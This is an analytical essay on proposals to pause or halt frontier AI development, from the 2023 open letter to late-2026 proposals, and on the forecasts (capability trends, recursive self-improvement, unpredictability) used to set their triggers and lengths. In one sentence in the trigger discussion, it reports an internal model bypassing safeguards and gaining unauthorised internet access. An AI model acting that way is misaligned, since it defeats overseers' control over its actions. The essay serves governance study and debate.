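# Forecasting assumptions behind proposals to pause or halt frontier AI development

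## What a pause proposal must specify, and three kinds of forecast that can support it

Proposals to pause AI development call for companies and governments to stop making frontier models more capable, either for a period or until some condition is met. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability of their time. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Since then, researchers, company employees and the heads of leading AI companies have proposed pauses lasting from fourteen days to several decades.

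Many of these people worry about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. They agree much less about forecasting. Some think measurements already show when dangerous systems will arrive. Others expect a particular process to bring them suddenly, and still others hold that nobody can say when they will come. Which view is right affects when a pause has to start and what could end it.

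### What a pause stops

To train a model, a company runs an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, which gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Developers measure this training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, and often use it as a stand-in for capability because they can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Deployment follows training and means running the finished model for customers or the company's own staff. The computation this takes is called inference. Research into better methods continues alongside both and raises algorithmic efficiency, so the same capability needs less compute each year.

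Several of the proposals stop frontier training and leave deployment alone. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban AI research in general or systems already on the market. In October 2026, Fithian and more than two dozen other researchers proposed a halt of perhaps ten years on making chips that can train new models, with chipmakers producing chips that can only run existing models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests a simpler rule in *How to pace the US frontier*, which is that a government could require companies to use all their compute for inference.

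In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour a broader stop that covers the deployment of frontier systems as well as their development. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

Research is hard to restrict because inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips. But limits on compute alone would weaken as algorithms improved. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a training run at a fixed compute limit would achieve what takes eight times as much compute today. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) points out that better algorithms also make any compute that escapes the rules more powerful. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but writes there for himself.) For this reason, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement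 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) restricts some research as well as large training runs.

### Pause, halt, pacing and conditional pause

A pause is a temporary stop to training or developing systems above a stated level. A halt has no end date and lasts until stated conditions hold, or for good. Pacing slows capability gains while training continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), uses the word this way and says explicitly that he does not mean halting.

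A conditional pause is a commitment to stop only if a test or an event shows a stated danger. For example, the LessWrong forum post *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* describes a pause in which developers would halt once METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a 50% time horizon above two months. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time.

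The labels overlap in practice. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei favours checkpoints that would require evidence of specific safety properties before a model at a defined capability level could advance. He calls this pacing, but it would work as a conditional pause, perhaps a long one, for a company that could not produce the evidence. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) combines the two, arguing that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown lasting many years.

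A proposal can also call for building the means to stop AI development without calling for a stop now. Barnett and Scher call this an Off Switch: the legal, technical and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous projects worldwide, ready for use if governments decide they need it. Carlsmith speaks of building the brakes. He also distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops all progress, from "green-lighting", which requires somebody to approve the next step once it is safe. He thinks green-lighting is harder to design internationally, because evaluators may need to see secrets that companies and states want to keep. To justify building the machinery, a forecaster need only show that danger is possible and that the machinery takes time to build.

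### Scope, trigger, length and lifting condition

A serious pause proposal must specify four things. The first is scope, meaning which activities stop, above what level, and for whom. Scope also includes where the halt applies. Barnett and Scher insist that theirs be global, because a halt that binds only the cautious leaves everyone else free to continue.

The trigger is the date, measurement or event that starts the pause. The date could be "now", the measurement could be a time horizon of two months, and the event could be an incident. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Any future trigger risks overshoot, meaning that developers pass the dangerous level before the trigger fires.

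A pause proposal must specify how long the pause will last, because chips, methods and data can accumulate unused during a pause and then allow a rapid catch-up, a problem known as overhang. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a related problem in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. Compute keeps growing during those five years even if both sides comply. A country that cheats would therefore need less and less time to reach the level at which development paused, and inspectors would have less time to catch it.

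The lifting condition is what must be true before anyone relaxes the restriction. Barnett and Scher want "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk", and think this could take decades of research. A pause of fixed length may end before its lifting condition is met, so a drafter who includes both should specify which one prevails.

Published proposals often leave a term unspecified. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on limits that none would cross until the ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but named neither the first limit nor a date for it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). Amodei likewise proposed capability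 thresholds for legislation without giving their values, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Leaving the numbers to negotiators or an agency may be sensible, but until someone sets them, we can't tell whether they would trigger a pause in time.

### Three grounds for setting the terms

Trend extrapolation projects a measured series, such as the time horizon, forward until it reaches a level that looks dangerous. The two-month threshold is a trigger of this kind. It assumes that the series will continue roughly as before and that somebody can say which level is dangerous. The second assumption gets much less attention than the first.

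A mechanism of sudden gain is a causal process that could make capability rise much faster than its past trend. The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. *AI breakout time*, another LessWrong post, argues that if each model speeds up work on its successor, the last fifth of the progress toward dangerous capability takes less time than the fifth before it, and that triggering a pause at a higher capability threshold leaves less time to react.

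Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development, though the size of the effect depends on what one counts. Anthropic's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The second figure is far smaller, but it is more relevant to a pause because it measures how fast models improve. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said it was hard to predict how much automated research would accelerate progress, and based their case on the real risk that it would.

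Irreducible surprise is the claim that no available method can predict when, or at what level, dangerous capability will appear. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to a driver in thick fog who knows that the Grand Canyon is near but has no idea where the edge is. He argues that slowing from 90 km/h to 50 is not enough and that the driver has to stop.

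Two terms from the study of extreme events help distinguish the last two grounds. In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Nicholas Taleb defined a black swan as an event of great consequence that nothing in past data convincingly pointed to and that people explain only afterwards. In response, Didier Sornette proposed the term "dragon king" in 2009 for an extreme event that does not belong to the same statistical family as smaller events of its kind, because a separate mechanism, often a self-amplifying feedback, produces it. That mechanism may leave traces in advance, so a dragon king can be partly predictable, unlike a black swan.

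If recursive self-improvement produced a sudden jump, it would be a dragon king, and it would make sense to look for its precursors. Irreducible surprise is closer to a black swan, though the fit is loose because people have been describing AI catastrophe for years but cannot foresee its timing. Taleb has a milder term, grey swan, for extreme events whose possibility people can partly take into account.

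### An invented example

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose everyone accepts one measure of capability, which is 1 today and doubles every four months.

(a) Forecasters know that danger begins at level 16, which is four doublings, or 16 months, away. The pause can therefore be triggered late. If bringing every developer to a stop takes two months, the trigger must be set half a doubling below that level, at about 11.3, which the trend reaches in month 14. To lift the pause, developers would have to show that their safeguards work at level 16. They could then train up to the next level known to be dangerous.

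(b) Danger still begins at level 16, but some process may multiply capability by eight without warning. The trigger should equal the danger level divided by the largest plausible jump, so it must be set at 2, one doubling and four months from the start. If research on algorithms could produce the jump, the pause must cover that research as well as large training runs. Evidence about the mechanism would justify lifting this pause. If experiments showed that the largest possible jump is twofold, the trigger would move up to 8, a year from the start. A precursor that reliably gave enough warning, or a rule that shut the process off, would also allow a later trigger. Safeguards tested only at level 2 would not be enough, since they might have to hold at 16 the next day.

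(c) Nobody knows the danger level, and forecasters spread their probability evenly over the next eight doublings. Half of that probability lies below level 16, so the middle estimate is 16 months, exactly as in (a). But each doubling has a one-in-eight chance of being the one that crosses the danger level. A society that tolerates a 1% risk reaches its limit after 0.08 doublings, which is 0.32 months, or about 10 days, at four months per doubling. With a tolerance of 10%, it has a little over three months. Each safe doubling also raises the risk of the next, because after the first, seven remain and the risk becomes one in seven.

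Waiting alone does not justify lifting the pause in (c), because after six months without new knowledge, the next ten days of progress carry the same 1% risk as before. The pause could end if research narrowed the range, for instance by ruling out danger in the first four doublings, which would allow 16 months of training. It could also end if somebody found an alignment method that works whatever the level turns out to be. Häggström's picture of slowing down has the same limitation, since a slower car gives the driver time to learn about the edge but helps only if the driver does learn something.

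The ten-day figure is less exact than it looks because it assumes an even spread over eight doublings, which is itself a forecast. A spread over eighty doublings would allow more than three months at the same 1%. Someone who believes that no method tells us anything about the danger level cannot justify either figure, and would have to argue for stopping based on the size of the possible harm.

### Main proposals, March 2023 to November 2026

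- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute asks for at least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- March 2023: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.
- May 2025: Barnett and Scher propose an Off Switch, to be followed by a global halt.
- Autumn 2025: the Statement on Superintelligence asks for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in.
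- November 2025: Scher and colleagues draft a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- July 2026: the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* ask the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.
- September 2026: Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, coordination among democracies and then global coordination.
- October 2026: Fithian and colleagues propose a ten-year stop to frontier training, built into the chips.
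- By November 2026: the AI Futures Project sets out Plan A, with a pause from 2035 to 2040.
- 22 November 2026: Pachocki proposes common capability limits tied to safety milestones.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei asks for a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build its successors, and Anthropic adopts 14 days.
- 30 November 2026: Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, with safeguards required before each threshold.

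## The 2023 calls: a six-month pause and an indefinite halt

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, which many people then considered the most capable model. They took advice from AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and from the heads of several nonprofits. The letter is dated 22 March but became public on the 28th, after someone broke its embargo on social media. When Fortune (2023) reported on it the next day, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By August 2026 the institute counted 31,810 signatures.

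### The terms of the letter

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the laboratories couldn't arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium, but it didn't specify how long that should last.

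During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, the letter claimed ample legal precedent for this standard and cited the OECD's AI principles, which require that a system not pose "unreasonable safety risk". The OECD standard is much weaker. An ordinary car meets it, but few people would call a car safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

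"Pause Giant AI Experiments" also sets a broader safety test, under which developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. Systems with larger possible effects require more confidence. Read together, these terms mean that the pause should last at least six months and end only when the safety test is met. But the letter does not specify what should happen after six months if the protocols aren't ready.

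### What the drafters forecast

Most of the letter's case rests on what had already happened. The drafters wrote that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper on early experiments with the model. They also described laboratories as locked in an out-of-control race. To get from these observations to a pause, a reader need only expect the laboratories to keep building larger models, which hardly anyone disputed. This is a very weak form of trend extrapolation, since the letter gives no measured series and no level at which danger begins.

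"Pause Giant AI Experiments" came closest to naming a threshold when it quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems and to limit the growth of compute. The letter says "That point is now," but it gives no measurement that set March 2023 apart from a year earlier or later.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" made a stronger claim about prediction, stating that nobody, including their creators, can "understand, predict, or reliably control" the systems AI labs were developing. This resembles irreducible surprise, but the drafters wanted developers to focus on making existing systems more interpretable and robust, so they thought research could help. Their claim was about the models and methods of 2023.

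The letter also warns of "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. If such abilities appear abruptly, making a model larger could be enough to cause a sudden gain, and a developer could finish a training run and find a dangerous ability that no smaller model had shown. This is the letter's best support for limiting the most powerful training runs. It does not support the six-month length, because the next large run would be as likely to produce a jump after the pause as before it. The letter does not mention recursive self-improvement.

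The Future of Life Institute was more explicit in its FAQ, published three days after the embargo broke. Its staff wrote that they assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they described as AI competitive with the best humans at almost any task, is possible and would come "sooner than many expected", though they granted that they might be wrong. That prediction is relative to other people's forecasts and gives no date. If many people expected AGI in 2070, the institute would be right if it arrived in 2050, 27 years after a six-month pause in 2023.

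The claim about prediction also makes the letter's safety test hard to pass. If developers can't predict what a larger model will do, they can't be confident about its effects before they train it, and training it to find out would break the pause. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, asked Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the institute, whether it isn't too late once there is a system to test. Tegmark answered that biologists handle such cases in safety laboratories, where governments regulate even the research. That is a reasonable answer, but it would allow dangerous training under close supervision, which the letter's test rules out.

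### Where the six months came from

The length of a pause could be based on the time left before AI becomes dangerous, the time the safety work needs, or the lead over rivals who don't pause. The institute did not estimate the time left before danger. As for the safety work, its staff conceded that the letter's governance measures, which included new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, auditing and liability rules, "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They hoped the pause would get companies to coordinate and help build political will for the rest.

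Only the argument about rivals bears on the choice of six months. They wrote that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. This limits how long a pause can be but doesn't justify choosing six months over three or nine. They also gave no estimate of how far behind the rivals were. They argued, too, that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system. If so, a rival's progress is a shared danger, and the lead of the country that pauses matters much less.

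Their precedent was the Asilomar conference of 1975 on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had halted some of these experiments after a public appeal in July 1974. At the conference, about seven months later, they banned certain kinds and wrote safety rules for others, so six months is a plausible time for drafting rules. But the biologists ended their halt when they had agreed on rules, not on a fixed date. The letter's other examples of paused technologies are human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics. Many countries have banned human cloning for decades with no end date, so those bans are precedents for an indefinite halt.

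Political feasibility better explains the choice of six months. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down. Many signatories had similar motives. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a student paper that was not peer reviewed, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 of the signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and the technology executive Alessandro Perilli doubted that any signatory expected the pause to happen. The people who replied may not be typical, but none of them mentioned a forecast behind the six months, which would be odd if there had been one. A call for a short pause is easier to sign than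 a call for a long one, and one signatory, James Koppel, thought the aim was to get as many people as possible onto common ground.

By September 2023 Tegmark was citing a date for AGI. He told Albergotti that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected it in 2026, with superintelligence within a year of it. On that forecast, about three years remained, and a six-month pause would have extended them to about three and a half. Anyone who believed the forecast and thought alignment was far from solved should have asked for much more. By then Tegmark was doing so. The Decoder reported that he wanted a pause on anything more powerful than existing models until they met agreed safety standards.

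### Yudkowsky's indefinite halt

TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's response on 29 March 2023. He thought six months better than nothing but had refused to sign, because he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. (He might have spared systems trained only on problems in biology, but would have dropped even that exception if it complicated matters.)

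Yudkowsky was very sure that if anybody built a superhumanly capable AI under conditions like those of 2023, everyone on Earth would die. He claimed no knowledge of the timing, writing that "we definitely can't calculate in advance what happens when" and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing.

The length of his halt comes from a third estimate, of how long the safety work would take. He wrote that it took more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long, which is thirty years or more. The analogy is loose, because the time one problem took is weak evidence about another, and he did not list the research that would fill those years. But his case against the letter holds even if the estimate is far too high, since five years is still ten times the letter's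 six-month minimum. He added that engineers normally learn from failures, but that nobody would be left to learn from a failure with superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky proposed a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms became more efficient. If efficiency doubled every year, the ceiling would fall to about a thousandth of its starting value in ten years. Governments would also have to track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

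Many readers took this last demand as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky denied this in notes added to the TIME text over the next two days, explaining that the allies should be ready to bomb such a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He didn't expect any government to adopt the plan, and presented it as what survival would require. His terms therefore follow from his forecasts more closely than the letter's do, but they depend on his near-certainty that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

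### PauseAI's open-ended pause

PauseAI, a network of volunteers and local groups that has protested outside AI companies since May 2023, adopted the open letter's GPT-4 threshold but not its six-month period. PauseAI (2024) asked for a worldwide pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve training runs and deployments. The group wrote that if the alignment problem proved unsolvable, nobody should ever train such systems, which would make the pause permanent.

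This proposal draws on all three kinds of forecast. The group extrapolated the falling cost of training and concluded that people might eventually train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore suggested limiting improvements to chips. It also said that publishing a much better algorithm could produce a sudden gain, and suggested restricting such publications. Its example was the transformer, the network design behind nearly all recent language models.

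PauseAI writes in its *FAQ* that superintelligence might take months or decades and that "nobody knows for sure". It adds that people have often underestimated AI progress. AI systems passed the SAT, the American college entrance exam, in April 2023, but three years earlier the forecast had been 2055. Given this uncertainty, the group concludes that people should act as if very little time is left.

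The condition for ending the pause has since become broader. In the PauseAI (2026) version of the proposal, a large enough coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it were safe, and could object to the values its developers had given it. Because this veto covers safe systems, a forecast of danger cannot justify it. The veto rests instead on a view about who should decide what superhuman AI is used for, and it could keep the pause in place long after the technical safety problem was solved.

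### From "nobody knows when" to "stop now"

Yudkowsky and PauseAI reach similar terms by a similar route, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Above some level of capability, an AI that nobody has aligned would cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody can say where that level lies, and a laboratory could pass it unawares.
3. There would be no second attempt.
4. So any trigger set above today's level might fire too late, and the stop should begin now.
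5. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, and learning how may take decades or prove impossible. So the stop should last until someone succeeds.

The case for halting now rests on uncertainty about the level at which AI becomes dangerous, while the lack of an end date comes from pessimism about alignment research. If researchers proved that two years of work would solve alignment, that uncertainty would still favour stopping now, but the halt would have an end date. If everyone knew the danger level exactly but alignment needed thirty years, developers could keep training until they reached that level.

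Step 4 is the weak step in the argument. If nobody knows when danger will come, it may be decades away, and PauseAI itself thinks most of the next models will likely pose no existential threat. The case for stopping now also requires that the chance of crossing the dangerous level soon is large enough to outweigh the downsides of a pause. The SAT example gives some reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but it is a single forecast about an exam and gives little evidence about the level at which AI becomes catastrophic.

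Yudkowsky's case for a halt relies on the size of the harm. If everyone would die, even a small chance of that in the next year may justify stopping, so the argument depends very little on the forecast. But the same reasoning would have supported a halt at GPT-3 and supports one today, so it gives no particular reason to stop in March 2023. The safe years since then don't refute it, because neither Yudkowsky nor PauseAI gave a date for the catastrophe. Amodei, who now wants to pace development, thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Evidence about that year's models cannot settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

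### Objections in 2023

The first critics included researchers whose work the letter cited. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, which is the first entry in the letter's footnotes. In a statement published by DAIR (2023), the paper's authors supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people don't have.

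The Future of Life Institute answered that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers, that it had supported the EU's AI Act, and that work on present and future dangers need not compete. In response to criticism about hype, its staff pointed to dangers that did not depend on AGI. In 2022, for example, researchers had shown that a model meant to design drugs could instead design new biochemical weapons.

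This defends the institute's priorities better than it defends the pause. The pause would have left every system already on the market in use, so it would have done almost nothing about the harms those systems were causing. A case for stopping only the training of stronger models has to rest on what stronger models might do. Many signatories' reasons for concern had the same problem. Most of those who answered Struckman and Kupiec did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in the letter, and many worried more about misinformation, fraud and emotional attachment to chatbots, which 2023 models could already cause. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observed that many signatories probably agreed on little besides the pause, and he asked that any shutdown have a coherent reason.

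Mitchell also objected that nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". The institute replied that most researchers accept training compute as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it didn't name one. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so any number would have relied on outside estimates. PauseAI later defined such models as those with more than 10¹² parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or capabilities that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's. The third test again requires a prediction, since a developer must judge before training what the model will be able to do.

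Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, argued that the trigger was unfair because it was set at the level OpenAI had already reached. Only OpenAI was thought to have matched GPT-4, so its competitors, some with links to signatories, could have kept improving until they drew level. The institute's assurance that six months was too short to catch up was about other countries, so it doesn't address companies catching up to GPT-4, which the trigger allows. If the purpose of the pause is to avoid dangers from systems more powerful than GPT-4, the only harm in five companies reaching that level is that all five could race onwards when the pause ends, perhaps with a stock of unused chips.

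### What happened to the GPT-4 trigger

No laboratory paused. Six months later, The Guardian (2023) reported that Tegmark blamed a "race to the bottom" between companies. He still considered the letter a success because it had started a public debate and the US Senate had held hearings. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 researchers, executives and others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement did not include a forecast of timing or a request to stop development.

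Developers, meanwhile, have built models far more capable than GPT-4. OpenAI's flagship is now GPT-6 Astra, and the tasks that frontier models can complete have grown from minutes of skilled human work to many hours. In March 2023, the letter's wording would have stopped the next generation of models without affecting existing ones. If a government adopted the same wording today, it would forbid training at a level that companies in several countries passed long ago, and governments would have to decide what to do about the models already above it.

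PauseAI has had to revise its wording for this reason. PauseAI (2025) no longer mentioned GPT-4 and asked for a pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". It kept the limits of 10¹² parameters and 10²⁵ FLOP, but replaced the criterion of capabilities beyond GPT-4's with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that researchers use to compare models. This threshold was almost the same as the old one, since OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 at its release.

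As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models while staying under that definition's compute limit. The exam score would still identify such models, however small and cheap they became, until inspectors had to police a great many developers. A limit on training also misses gains made after training. Daniel Tan, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that companies increasingly improve results by using more compute when a model answers a question.

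A trigger defined relative to the current frontier does not become obsolete, which may be why PauseAI now refers to the most powerful systems and Tegmark to anything stronger than "what we have now". But such a trigger is not tied to a fixed level of danger, so it permits more powerful systems with each year that a pause is delayed. It would have limited developers to the level of GPT-4 in 2023 and would limit them to that of GPT-6 Astra today.

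## Trend series: what extrapolation can and cannot time

A trigger can also be a fixed value on a measured scale, so that it doesn't become less strict with delay. Pause proposals mostly draw on four such scales. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index track what models can do, while training compute and algorithmic efficiency track what developers put into them. All four have risen steeply for years, which makes it tempting to extend the trend to predict when a trigger will be reached.

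### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

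This number measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. The agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, and is not 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

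The best-known result comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The old set had given 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so some of the faster growth comes from the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizon of the first GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214.

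These differences matter a great deal for a pause. For example, the LessWrong proposal would have developers halt at a 50% horizon of two months, or about 334 working hours. If the frontier stood at 16 hours in April 2026, it was 4.4 doublings short of that trigger.

| Models used for the fit | Doubling time | Time to a two-month horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 13 months | May 2027 |
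| Since 2023 | 131 days | 19 months | November 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 28 months | August 2028 |

METR's doubling times thus give dates 15 months apart, and the starting point of 16 hours is also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler redid the analysis with the uncertainty about human completion times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less robust. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or between three and a half and eight months at the rates in the table. To guard against an error of that size, a regulator who wants to stop development at a two-month horizon would have to set the trigger at about 145 hours, which is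 less than one month of work.

William Fithian, the statistician who helped propose the ten-year stop, found a different problem with the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that, for AI, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started at 3.5 minutes, so some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was within this easier range, and a line fitted through those years may overstate how fast models were improving. This problem doesn't affect growth since early 2025, because the frontier was past 30 minutes by then.

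The series has also run short of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even below that limit, the estimates were imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is almost eleven months of progress even at the 89-day rate.

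METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). The longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but it still publishes a horizon only once a model is public, and it doesn't promise to test every model. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A trigger that relied on METR's public series would have missed them.

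### Capability scores, compute and efficiency

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical model estimates each AI system's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so the index can rely on harder benchmarks as models max out the older ones. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports ECI scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

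A single score hides differences between fields. Astra reaches 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. A limit of 165 on the overall index would stop Astra and allow Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 is better at software engineering, which probably matters more than mathematics for building the next AI.

The points also mean little on their own, and some forecasters convert them into task lengths. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a doubling every four months equals 15 points a year. But the rule comes from models that METR could still measure. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His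 estimate extends the rule beyond the range where anyone has checked it.

Training compute is easier to measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) reports, citing Epoch, that the compute used to train top models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years, or a factor of about 4.5 a year. But compute indicates capability only if the quality of algorithms is held fixed.

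Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain per year. Other estimates are about sixfold per year, and the highest range from 16-fold to 60-fold. Much of this difference probably comes from what people count. Estimates based on benchmark scores also include gains from better training data and from training small models on the answers of large ones. Under a cap on training, the gains from training small models this way would end once they caught up with the best existing model, so the highest rates might not last.

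### Compute caps while algorithms improve

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with two thresholds for training compute (Miotti 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*). States would ban the development and use of any system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to follow safety rules, such as outside audits and risk assessments. States would also ban human-level AI, however little compute it needed.

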